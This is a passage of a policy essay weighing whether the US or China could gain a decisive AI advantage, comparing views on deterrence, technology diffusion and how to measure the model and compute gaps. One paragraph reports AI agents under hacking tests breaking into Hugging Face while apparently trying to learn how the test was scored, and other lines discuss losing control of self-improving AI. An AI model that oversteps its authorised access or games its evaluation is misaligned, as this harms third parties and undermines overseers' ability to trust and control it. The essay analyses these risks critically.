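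AI also differs from nuclear weapons in how much a thief can copy. A spy could carry bomb designs out of Los Alamos but not the uranium and plutonium, so the Soviet Union had to build an industry to make its own. A thief can copy an entire AI model, but would still need the computing power to run many copies of it, which is the nearest equivalent to uranium.

Sam Roggeveen, discussing Wang's letter for the Lowy Institute, adds that being first to build the atomic bomb mattered enormously in the Second World War, which would have ended differently if Germany or Japan had built it first. It is less clear that coming second, third or even fourth made as much difference in the Cold War. Believing that the US must win therefore also involves judging how close the US and China are to open war.

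### Sabotage and preventive attack

If a rival could neither catch up with nor copy the leading system, it might try to destroy it. Hendrycks and colleagues base a form of deterrence on this possibility and call it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. A state that made a bid for superintelligence could expect its rivals to secretly sabotage its training runs, then launch open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. If every government expected this, none would make the attempt. Decisive advantage might be technically possible, but no state would keep a growing lead long enough to obtain it.

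For deterrence to work, governments would have to notice a dangerous project in time and be able to stop it. A commenter on Hendrycks's post *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* objected that cyberattacks rarely disable anything for more than days or weeks, and that the US has dozens of large data centre campuses. Some progress also comes from better algorithms, which missiles cannot destroy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that better algorithms and methods for spreading training across many sites would eventually let a project do without large data centres. They think sabotage could slow the leading country for a while but probably not stop it permanently.

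They also worry that better security could make MAIM more dangerous. A government that could no longer sabotage a project quietly would have only missiles left, and might fire them at a data centre because of bad intelligence. Nuclear deterrence gives each side fairly clear limits, but the level of AI capability that should trigger an attack would keep changing, and all the main governments would have to share a belief about where it was.

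Rendall and his co-authors give reasons to doubt that a country would start a war over a training run. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and bombing a nuclear power's data centres to stop apparently harmless research would be extraordinarily risky. But the US risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and a government might do the same if it saw clear signs of an intelligence explosion in a rival's laboratories. Tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, would add to the danger.

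A government could attack because it believed decisive advantage was possible, even if it was not. Karl Mueller, who contributed to the same volume as Fearon, emphasises that stability depends on what leaders expect AGI to do. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive American response, one that would require bypassing the government's normal procedures. Officials who talk publicly about winning permanent dominance may therefore help to provoke an attack that prevents their country from achieving it.

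Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, suggest making AI infrastructure resilient enough to survive an attack, as the superpowers did with their nuclear forces. A rival would then gain less by striking first. The same protection would weaken MAIM, because the threat of sabotage cannot deter a project that would survive it. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on which danger seems greater, a war over AI or an unrestrained race to build it.

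### Keeping the lead and keeping control

Finally, the winner would have to make its position last. Aschenbrenner hopes the US could do this mostly by negotiation. As Amadori and colleagues report, once the US was clearly going to win, it would offer China and other rivals security from interference and a share of the benefits in return for limits on their own AI. But the offer works only if the rivals believe they have lost. If China could still destroy American cities, it might refuse to let inspectors into its data centres, as North Korea has refused to give up its nuclear weapons.

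Mateusz observes that most advocates of racing do not explain what the winner would do with its advantage. His extreme example is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose inhabitants live with Stone Age technology and have violently resisted outsiders' attempts at contact. No modern state has been able to impose its will on them without doing morally unacceptable harm. The example is a weak guide to great-power politics because nobody has much to gain from controlling the island, but it shows how much a winner's power depends on the harm it is prepared to do. Mateusz thinks that with only a partial advantage, the US might be able to defeat China in a war but still suffer heavy losses. That ability would be useful in negotiations but would fall short of world domination.

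All of this assumes that the winner controls its AI. Hendrycks and colleagues regard loss of control as the default result if a state lets AI improve itself at full speed. A country might then win the race without gaining the advantage, which could go to the AI or to no one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see this as a reason to doubt decisive advantage even if an intelligence explosion is likely, because the rapid progress that creates the lead also leaves less time to check the system.

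There is already some evidence that AI agents are hard to control. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and found that they seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. The incident was far from an AI takeover, but a state that used thousands of such agents against an enemy would need them to attack only the targets it chose.

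Advocates of racing answer that a large lead makes control easier. With what Aschenbrenner calls a "healthy lead", the US could pause for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to make sure its systems were safe. That pause would cut a two-year lead to 18 months, but it would leave a country that was only two months ahead four months behind. So the argument is sound for a country with a long lead, but a country with a short one has little reason to pause, and trying to lengthen the lead may make the rival race harder.

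A second answer is that researchers need powerful models to learn how to control them, and can use those models to help with the work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this may be partly true, but point out that doubling the speed of development halves the time available to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. Faster safety research would have to make up for that loss.

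A country might also gain a decisive advantage before its AI became too capable to control. This is most plausible for a narrow capability such as finding flaws in an enemy's software, where people could still choose the targets and approve each attack. It is harder to imagine for a system that designs new weapons, runs the factories and plans a disarming strike faster than any official can follow.

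## How power shifts when AI is a general-purpose technology

Even if AI never produces a decisive weapon, one country could slowly become stronger than another by making better use of AI. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that power usually shifted this way in past industrial revolutions. In his theory, countries rise by spreading a general-purpose technology through their whole economy, and who invented it matters much less.

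Ding argues against the older "leading sectors" theory, which holds that a country overtakes its rivals by dominating the newest industries early, while profits are high and competitors are few. American policymakers reasoned this way in the 1980s, when they feared that Japan would become the leading economy through consumer electronics and semiconductors (Wellisz 2024, *Tomorrow's Electricity*). Ding expects the important gains to come decades after the invention, from a wide range of ordinary industries. Believers in the older theory will therefore worry about who owns the best AI laboratories, while those who agree with Ding will ask how many hospitals, banks and factories have people who can put AI to work.

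### How the US overtook its rivals before 1914

Between 1870 and 1914, Germany did what the leading-sector theory recommends. Its universities trained outstanding research chemists, and by 1913 its companies made well over three-quarters of the world's synthetic dyes. But the US became the leading economy. Ding argues this was because American industry was better at spreading interchangeable manufacturing, which uses specialised machine tools to cut metal parts so precisely that any copy of a part will fit.

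American government armouries had worked out much of the method while making guns. Sewing machines, bicycles and cars also needed precisely cut metal, so a toolmaker who solved a problem for one industry could sell the solution to the next. Factory owners also needed people to choose, set up and repair the machines. Congress helped train these people in 1862 by granting states land to pay for colleges that taught agriculture and engineering. Engineers founded the American Society of Mechanical Engineers in 1880 and used it to share methods and promote common standards. A standard screw, for example, let factories combine machines and parts from different suppliers.

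Ding calls this kind of education and training a country's skill infrastructure. British engineers invented many of the early machine tools, but in his account the US did more to widen the supply of practical mechanical engineers and standardise their work. His theory centres on institutions that help a whole economy absorb new technology, according to *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a summary from the Elliott School at his own university.

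The US also had more people than Germany (about 97 million to 67 million in 1913), plentiful raw materials, and high wages that made labour-saving machines worth buying. The case is therefore good evidence that dominating the chemical industry wasn't enough, but weaker evidence that engineering colleges made the difference. Similarly, Japan did well in electronics and never overtook the US, but a property crash and an ageing population also held it back. Ding adds a statistical analysis to his case studies, which helps, because three industrial revolutions are a small sample.

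Ding concluded that the US was better placed than China to develop the skills AI requires, because it was more likely to have computer scientists and AI specialists working throughout its economy. He acknowledged that such forecasts are speculative. His conclusion also depends on AI turning out to be a general-purpose technology like the earlier ones.

### Invention, application and adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar argument about AI itself in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, and they expect it to transform the economy over decades. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing products that use them, and adopting those products. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026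 keynote to AI researchers, Narayanan divided adoption into an early stage and a much slower stage of adaptation, in which organisations change how they work.

| Stage | Electricity | AI in software development | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Generators, alternating current | Language models | Ideas, computing power |
| Application | Motors, appliances | Coding agents | Testing in real conditions |
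| Early adoption | Motors replace steam engines in old factories | Programmers hand some coding to agents | Habits, learning |
| Adaptation | Owners rebuild factories around production lines | Perhaps each team makes its own software | Organisation, training, law |

Electricity took a long time to go through these stages. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, and for nearly 40 years the effect barely showed in productivity statistics. Electric motors supplied about 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900 and more than half by 1920. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power around the building, which saved little. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and arranged the machines in the order of the work. They also had to change how they trained, hired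 and supervised workers, and nobody knew the best way to do this until many factories had tried.

In medicine, transport and other areas where mistakes can do serious harm, safety concerns slow adoption further. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on doctors who had already spotted the infection. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, to make decisions about them. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods, partly because simpler models are easier to check.

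Self-driving cars show how the need for safety can slow learning. The game-playing program AlphaZero became better than any human at chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through practice, but this took over two decades because developers could put them on harder roads only after they had proved safe on easier ones.

Regulation often turns these concerns into legal requirements. The US Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices, for example, and the European Union's AI Act sets strict rules for high-risk systems. Organisations also have knowledge that nobody has written down, such as which supplier needs a phone call before a deadline. An AI system may have to learn this separately in each company, and companies may not want to share the data.

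### The arithmetic of adoption

A simple formula shows how a country with weaker AI could gain more from it:

productivity gain ≈ share of work affected × share adopting × cost saving

The first term is the share of the economy's work, measured by cost, that AI could do or help with. The second is the share of that work for which people use AI, and the third is the share of the cost they save by using it. The formula follows from Hulten's theorem, a standard result in economics that a small improvement in one part of an efficient economy raises overall productivity in proportion to that part's size.

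Suppose AI could affect 20 percent of the work in each of two countries of equal size. Country A has better models, but country B's firms use theirs more widely.

| Country | Work affected | Adoption | Cost saving | Productivity gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 25% | 30% | 1.5% |
| B | 20% | 50% | 24% | 2.4% |

In a hypothetical case, country A's models save 30 percent on the work they are used for and country B's save 24 percent, but A uses its models for 25 percent of its work and B for 50 percent. B therefore saves more overall, 12 percent compared with A's 7.5 percent. A could catch up by improving its models until they save 48 percent, or by keeping its current models and raising adoption to 40 percent.

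Better models can also do more kinds of work, which increases the share of work they affect. If A's models could affect 32 percent of work while B's remained at 20 percent, the two countries would gain equally. B comes out ahead in the example only because the gap in adoption is larger than the gap in quality, so a strategist would have to measure both gaps before deciding whether to work on adoption or quality.

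Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study which found that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it was used in only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours. The study estimated that this use raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percent, which implies that AI saved about a quarter of the time on the work it was used for. These figures are more than two years old, but they show that a technology can have many users and still produce a small gain.

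The formula is less reliable for large changes, because the tasks that AI doesn't speed up limit output. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code is about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest is deciding what to build, then testing, delivering and maintaining it. If AI made the coding ten times as fast and changed nothing else, the whole job would still take about 70 percent as long as before.

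### From a larger economy to national power

The gains in the example are one-off increases. If they took ten years to arrive, B would grow less than 0.1 percentage points a year faster than A. If both economies started out producing $20 trillion a year, B would end up with about $180 billion more annual output than A. If B spent 3 percent of this on its armed forces, it would have an extra $5.4 billion a year for them, about enough for one nuclear-powered submarine.

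The balance of power shifts only if one country keeps finding new uses for the technology and grows faster than the other for a long time. If two economies start at the same size and one grows 3 percent a year while the other grows 2 percent, the first is only 5 percent larger after five years, 22 percent larger after 20 years, and 48 percent larger after 40 years.

Ding concentrates on economic power because he considers it the easiest kind to convert into others. In ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, he explains that a government can turn economic strength into military strength, and that continued development improves a country's reputation abroad. But the conversion takes time and depends on politics. The American economy was larger than Britain's by about 1880, yet the US kept only a small peacetime army until the 1940s. It then built around 300,000 military aircraft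 during the Second World War. Ding's theory is therefore little help in predicting who would win a war over Taiwan in the next five years.

In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor apply this reasoning to the US and China. They expect neither country to hold a lasting lead in models, because hundreds of thousands of people know how to develop AI and most of them work for private companies, where secrets are hard to keep. If so, the country that uses AI better gains more, whoever developed it. In May 2025 they thought Chinese companies were at most 6 to 12 months behind in models, and that the US had a more important advantage in digitisation, cloud computing and workforce training.

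Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their 2025 essay. Slow economic effects are a reason to doubt that AI will soon transform national wealth, but they are much weaker evidence about the risk of a sudden cyberattack.

### Replies and revisions

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor explained that they expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly. They therefore thought it was a mistake that some people became more sympathetic to their view after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many that year. On their account, neither a weak model nor a breakthrough should change how people judge their argument. This makes their position more robust, but it also means that benchmark scores can't test it, and the evidence has to come from how people and organisations use AI.

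They also replied to claims that AI is spreading faster than any earlier technology, arguing that making a tool available to everyone is only one step in its diffusion. ChatGPT's rapid early growth soon slowed, and the service apparently took about a year to go from 100 million to 200 million users. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users used them on any given day.

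Narayanan and Kapoor at first dismissed the feeling that AI is arriving unusually fast as a cognitive bias, but they now think it has a real cause. Early internet users had years to get used to the idea while they waited for cheaper computers and faster connections, whereas a new AI feature can reach everyone on the same day, so people immediately have to decide whether to use it. They think this has probably made diffusion slightly faster.

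The most important revision concerns recursive self-improvement. "AI as Normal Technology" rejected a fast takeoff and discussed self-improvement only briefly, which surprised Scott Alexander, who considers it central. Five months later, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor acknowledged that they were more likely to be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement. By July 2026, Narayanan described the framework as correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave self-improvement as an example of what might cause one.

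Narayanan still doubts that self-improvement in a laboratory would suddenly transform the economy. A new medical treatment often needs clinical trials that involve thousands of people and last 10 to 15 years, and a better model can't produce the results before the patients have taken the drug. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation that will study both self-improvement and the pace of diffusion. They still expect human and organisational change to limit the speed of AI's effects more than capabilities do.

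### Whether AI could spread much faster than electricity

The LessWrong essay *AI is not normal technology* objects that AI's effects could be gradual at first even if AI is unlike earlier technologies. This is a fair criticism of arguments that rest only on precedent. The 40-year delay with electricity had particular causes, so it is a useful guide to AI only if similar causes still apply.

Unlike earlier general-purpose technologies, AI may be able to install itself. People had to redesign factories for electric motors, but an AI agent can read a company's documents, connect itself to the databases and write a training course for the staff. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) sees no reason why AI couldn't learn to do anything a person can do, including managing other AIs. If it lacks a skill, developers could pay people to record themselves at work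 and train the next model on the recordings. Unwritten knowledge would then slow adoption only until someone collected it.

Narayanan replies that factory owners also hoped to replace steam directly with electricity, and it didn't work. He adds that AI agents are still too unreliable to replace workers directly. His team tested models released by three leading companies over about two years and found that accuracy rose dramatically, while reliability improved by only five to ten percentage points. An agent with 70 percent accuracy might always succeed on the same 70 percent of tasks, so a company could safely give it those tasks. Or it might have a 30 percent chance of failing at any task, so someone would have to check all its work.

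Reliability is a technical problem that developers may solve, but institutions could be a more lasting obstacle. American air traffic control still depends on mid-20th-century technology, despite the high cost of not modernising it. AI might write a replacement system quickly, but it couldn't by itself make regulators, airlines and unions agree to use it. In less regulated industries, new companies could avoid this problem by organising around AI from the start and taking customers from older firms. Adoption could therefore be quick in advertising and software but slow in hospitals and power grids.

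AI might also supply the skills whose scarcity slowed the spread of earlier technologies. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) forecasts that automation will expand the effective workforce of each leading American laboratory from thousands to hundreds of thousands. If similar systems could do the engineering in ordinary companies, a country would no longer need to spend decades training engineers before adopting AI widely.

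This is a more serious problem for Ding than for Narayanan and Kapoor, because Ding uses engineering skills to explain which country comes out ahead. A country with few engineers could rent AI engineers to make up for the shortage if it had enough computing power or could buy access abroad. Compute would then matter for diffusion as well as for the frontier, and a country that controlled the supply could slow its rival's adoption too.

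Narayanan expects people to remain necessary but to do different work. He compares the future office worker to a crane operator, who lets the machine do the lifting but stays in control. Employment in software has grown about 10,000-fold since programmers wrote in machine code, even though each new generation of tools made them far more productive. On this view, a country would still need many people who understood both AI and, say, steelmaking well enough to decide what the AI should do and check the result. The argument is convincing while AI is worse at judging work than at producing it, but would be much less so if that changed.

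Finally, AI may be advancing too fast for the slow adoption of past technologies to be a good guide. Electrification required power stations, wiring and new buildings, while AI reaches people through phones and computers they already own. In the US, 40 percent of adults used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, while only 20 percent used personal computers within three. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the comparison ignores how expensive computers were and how many hours people spent on them. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026) goes further and describes people's use of generative AI as entirely ordinary, even boring.

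Rapid AI progress could speed up adoption or delay it. A company gains more from adopting a better model and risks more by falling behind its competitors. But if it expects a much better model in six months, it may wait to retrain its staff and reorganise its departments.

Ding's conclusion could hold even if organisations adapted to AI much faster. Suppose they take ten years instead of 40, and a rival gets equally good models six months after the leader. The head start is only 5 percent of the time needed to adapt, and differences in skills and organisation could easily outweigh it. If adaptation took one year, the same head start would cover half of it, and the country with the best models would have a large economic advantage while its lead lasted.

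A laboratory, an intelligence agency and a few military units might be enough to gain a decisive advantage without wide adoption of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this in *AGI is not a milestone*. They say AI self-improvement could have some sudden effects even if wide adoption remained slow, so they recommend building early warning systems to detect self-improvement.

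## Which US–China gap each belief says to measure

Someone who expects a decisive advantage needs to know what is happening inside a few laboratories in each country. They would look at how many months China's best model is behind America's, what each side has built but not released, how much computing power either could put into one project, and how much AI research is already automated. Someone who expects AI to spread as electricity did would look at how many firms and public offices use it, what a completed task costs, how many robots factories install, how much electricity is available, and whose models foreign companies build on.

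Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology, told a House committee in April 2026 that the US would hold the decisive advantage "if everything boiled down to compute and the race to AGI". Indicators of diffusion are more mixed, and several are hard to compare across the two countries.

### The lead in models

Recent estimates of the model gap range from about one month to more than a year. In the table, the figures for DeepSeek V4 Pro come from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), and those for GLM-5.2 come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The forecast and the estimates for Moonshot's Kimi K3 come from *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026). Epoch AI calculated the range for 2023 to 2025.

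| Months behind | Chinese model | Basis of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2–1.6 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis index |
| About 2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Tests DeepSeek chose to publish |
| About 4 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | US government hacking tests |
| 4.4–5.3 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index |
| About 6 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | US government tests in all subjects |
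| About 8 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | US government tests in all subjects |
| 4–14, average 7 | Best models, 2023–2025 | Epoch Capabilities Index |
| About 11 | A future model | Forecast time to match Claude Mythos Preview |

DeepSeek V4 appears twice because DeepSeek and CAISI used different tests. CAISI fixed its list in advance and included two tests that are not public. The results hardly differed in competition mathematics, where DeepSeek V4 scored 97 percent on one set of problems and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100. But on a private test of rewriting programs in another language, DeepSeek V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Developers can train for well-known public tests, and a test on which every model scores above 90 percent can't show much about who is ahead.

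The two indexes rate Kimi K3 differently for a similar reason. Artificial Analysis gives 58 percent of its weight to agents and short coding problems, while the Epoch index adjusts for each test's difficulty. scaling01 prefers the Epoch index, but Kimi K3's score on it was preliminary, with a 90 percent interval 4.3 points wide. OpenAI's models have gained about 14 points a year, so the interval spans three or four months of progress at that rate.

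The gap also varies by subject. GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in hacking than overall. But a month later, British and American government testers found Kimi K3 significantly below the newest American models in hacking (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). A strategist worried about a disabling cyberattack should give that result more weight than an average over many subjects.

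Most of these estimates measure the gap backward, as the time since American models were as good as the Chinese model is now. scaling01 also measured it forward, forecasting that around March 2027 Chinese models would match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. The 90 percent interval runs from about nine to 14 months after the announcement. The forward gap matters more for decisive advantage because it is the time a leader has to use a capability that its rival lacks.

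Newspapers often report the gap as a percentage instead. Caixin Global (2026) gave 2.7 percent, from Stanford University's AI Index, and in October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3 percent. The Stanford figure appears to come from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. According to The Next Web (2026), the best American model scored 1,503 in March 2026 and the best Chinese one 1,464. The difference of 39 points is 2.7 percent of the Chinese score, but the scale has no natural zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every score, the gap would fall to 1.6 percent even though the models had not changed.

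On this kind of scale, a 39-point lead means the American model should win about 56 percent of votes against the Chinese one. CAISI uses a similar scale for its harder tests, on which GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead of DeepSeek V4. On a task where DeepSeek V4 had an even chance of success, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time. Two models can therefore seem almost equal to people asking everyday questions and still differ greatly at difficult work.

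The US lead seems to have grown since the summer. Dan Wang put it at six to nine months in the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, published on 12 November 2026. Later that month, the technology writer Michael Parekh (2026) put it at nine months, up from a range of three to six months, in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*. TMTPost's *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?") attributes China's earlier progress to engineering and distillation, and argues that scarce compute and tighter controls on distillation now make catching up harder.

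The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) gives examples, based on unnamed people familiar with the companies. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but may not do so until 2027, partly because American companies have become better at blocking distillation. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but expects the interval to grow to a year or more if it loses access to chips in foreign data centres, which a US rule has restricted since 19 November. Its next major model could then slip from January to July 2027. If that July release were the first Chinese model to match Mythos Preview, the forward gap would be 15 months.

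These delays suggest that part of China's position depends on American technology. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates what Chinese developers achieve with domestic chips, talent and data from what they gain through smuggled chips, distillation and espionage. The purpose is to work out how the gap would change if American companies slowed down. A rival that relied heavily on copying would slow down too, while one with strong research of its own would catch up, and a count of months doesn't show which of these would happen.

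### Unreleased models and automated research

Release dates can understate a lead. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. In a short takeoff, the delay could be much longer. Chinese developers could also hold models back, so comparing public models can overstate or understate the gap.

The share of AI research that AI does would give earlier warning. The most direct measure from an American company is Anthropic's August 2026 figure of 26 percent, which counts work that AI completed with only high-level supervision. Chinese companies have not published a comparable series. A test of writing fast code for AI chips is a partial substitute, because researchers need such code to run experiments cheaply. According to scaling01, Kimi K3 matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on this test. The result is a reason to doubt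 that China is far behind in every part of AI research, though a model can write excellent chip code and still be poor at choosing which experiments to run.

### Computing power for one large project

A country can close a gap in models with a single release, but building chip factories takes years. Strategists who expect a short takeoff therefore also count AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models. In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Barath Harithas, for example, estimated that the US would have 14.3 million accelerators and China 4.6 million by the end of 2025.

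Harithas's figures are forecasts based on data from the research firm SemiAnalysis. His American total combines 13.26 million chips at AI laboratories and large cloud companies with 1.05 million at other commercial data centres. For China he counted 790,000 Nvidia A800 and H800 chips that Chinese companies bought before the US banned them in 2023; about 1.9 million weaker Nvidia chips, such as the H20; and about 1.9 million Huawei chips.

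The Huawei figure looks too high. City Journal reported a US Commerce Department estimate that Huawei's manufacturer could make only 200,000 of Huawei's top AI chip. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) described 800,000 Huawei chips in 2025 as double the highest public estimate, which implies an estimate of 400,000. If Huawei made 400,000 in each of the two years that Harithas counted, China's total would fall to about 3.5 million and the American advantage would rise from threefold to fourfold.

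Other omissions make China look weaker than it is. Harithas left out smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent abroad. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a Fortune commentary, says Chinese companies and the Chinese military have $10 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips. At $30,000 to $40,000 each, that would be 250,000 to 330,000 chips, few beside the national total but many beside the 790,000 A800s and H800s. (Jensen Huang, whom Nvidia's board reinstated in late November, told Congress that the company had broken no trade laws.)

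A count also treats a weak chip as equal to a strong one. The H20 has about 15 percent of the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H100 but faster memory, so it is poor at training models and quite good at running them. A strategist interested in the frontier would count it as a small fraction of an H100, while one interested in adoption might count it as nearly a whole one. So Wang's November 2026 estimate that the US has about seven times China's compute capacity doesn't contradict Harithas, who counted chips.

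Harithas thinks the measure should be whether China can centralise enough compute for at least one developer to match the American leaders, rather than national totals. When he wrote, the largest American training runs used about 100,000 chips, only 2 percent of his total for China. He thought China could match these, and possibly clusters of 300,000 to 500,000 chips or more. But if one model needs millions of chips by 2030, as he expects, China will no longer be able to assemble them from a mixed supply.

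This is a good correction to comparisons of national totals, since the American chips are also divided among competing companies. But the 2 percent figure understates the difficulty, because matching the arithmetic speed of 100,000 H100s would take about 670,000 H20s. The standard rose further in 2026 with OpenAI's Astra, which has 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips, each more than twice as fast as an H100. Matching those would take over a quarter of China's A800s and H800s, which belong to several Chinese companies. Beijing would have to take chips from some of its most successful firms or persuade them to work together.

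Centralising compute would also slow adoption, because chips training one giant model are not available to serve banks and hospitals. CSIS's *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* reports that in May 2025 Wang Qi, a vice-president in Tencent's cloud business, called limited computing resources the most severe problem. He said tighter US controls would widen the US–China gap in AI adoption in the short term. Compute is therefore an indicator under both beliefs, though one strategist would measure how much the largest project has and the other how much is left for everyone else.

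Finally, satellite pictures and shipping records don't show whether a chip is training a frontier model, serving customers or sitting unused. Chinese media reported in early 2025 that up to 80 percent of the country's newly built computing capacity was unused, often because local governments had built data centres without customers. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said later that year that his company had chips it couldn't plug in for lack of power. Harithas also expects China to conceal large clusters, perhaps beside aluminium smelters whose electricity use would disguise them, so that the US might discover a major advance one or two years late.

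### Adoption by firms and governments

A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026 in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. In computing and publishing the share is above 60 percent. The bureau's survey, which runs every two weeks and draws on a sample of about 1.2 million nonfarm businesses with employees, asks whether the business used AI in the past two weeks. Until late 2025 the question covered only the production of goods or services. The bureau then extended it to any business function, and the reported rate rose from about 10 to 17 percent. Part of that rise came from the broader question rather than from rapid adoption.

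The survey also gives a small shop the same weight as a large manufacturer. Suppose an economy has 90 firms with five workers each and ten firms with 500, and only the large firms use AI. Then 10 percent of firms have adopted AI, but those firms employ 92 percent of workers. Neither number measures how much of the work involves AI, which determines the productivity gain.

China has no public series with the same design. Its best regular figures come from the China Internet Network Information Center, an official body that surveys people rather than firms. It counted 602 million users of generative AI at the end of 2025, or 42.8 percent of the population. That share can't be compared with the American 25 percent, because it includes students using chatbots for homework. The closest American figure is the 40 percent of adults who used generative AI in August 2024, but that is 16 months older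 and excludes children.

An American think tank took a better approach and surveyed companies in both countries. Zhou (2026), in *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms*, reports that the think tank found Chinese AI impressive in robotics and manufacturing. However, 1,181 firms is a small sample for two economies of this size. Even if half were chosen at random from each country, each national percentage would have a margin of error of about four points, and any breakdown by industry would be much less certain. The survey is evidence about where Chinese firms are strong, but it can't establish which country uses AI more overall.

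Governments are even harder to compare. American federal agencies publish lists of their AI projects, in which a trial with ten users counts the same as a system that processes every tax return. China has no equivalent national list. Until both countries report something like the share of cases or working hours that involve AI, claims that one government is ahead will rest mostly on examples.

### Cost, robots, electricity and foreign users

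AI that costs less per task is worth using for more kinds of work, and China is competitive on this measure. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, the cheapest American model of similar ability, on seven benchmarks. DeepSeek V4 cost less on five, and its cost ranged from 53 percent less to 41 percent more than GPT-5.4 mini's. Prices per token would have been a poor guide to these costs because DeepSeek charged more than twice as much for new input but less for output, so which model is cheaper depends on the task.

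CAISI's comparison covers only tasks that both models solved. If a cheap model fails more often, someone has to catch the failures and redo the work, which can easily cost more than the tokens did. Published prices may also be below a company's costs. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a commission that advises Congress on China, says Chinese laboratories sell their flagship products at a steep discount to American ones. The discount helps adoption while it lasts, but it could come from either efficient engineering or a willingness to lose money.

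China's lead in robots is much clearer. The International Federation of Robotics counted 295,000 new industrial robots in China in 2024 and about 34,000 in the US. China was still ahead in Stanford's 2026 AI Index, according to *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026). But China has about eight times as many factory workers, so the two countries install robots at roughly the same rate per worker. Many of these robots repeat a programmed movement and use no AI. Factories that use them have engineers who can run automated equipment, which should make it easier to add AI later.

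Electricity is another Chinese strength. City Journal reports that China added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, while the US added roughly 50. Most of the Chinese addition was wind and solar, which produce far less over a year than they would if they always ran at full output, and most of the power will go to uses other than AI. A national surplus also doesn't help a data centre that has no grid connection. Still, a country that can build this quickly is less likely to run short of power as AI use grows.

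Chinese models have also gained many foreign users and developers, partly because companies publish the weights and let others adapt them. In September 2025, NIST (2025), the agency that includes CAISI, reported that downloads of DeepSeek models had risen nearly 1,000 percent since January, to about 11 times the starting level. That level was low because DeepSeek was little known outside China before January. Downloads are also a bad measure of use. A student may try a model once and delete it, automated systems may fetch the same file thousands of times, and a cloud company may download it once and serve a million people.

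A popular model can also bring in little revenue. Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, although that figure had doubled every year since 2022. When an American company adapts a free Chinese model and runs it on Nvidia chips, China gains influence over how developers build AI, while most of the money stays with American firms. USCC worries that the US could lose the global user base and, with it, the ability to set technical standards. Measuring that loss would require knowing which models foreign companies depend on for important work, rather than which ones they have tried.

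### The same figures under both beliefs

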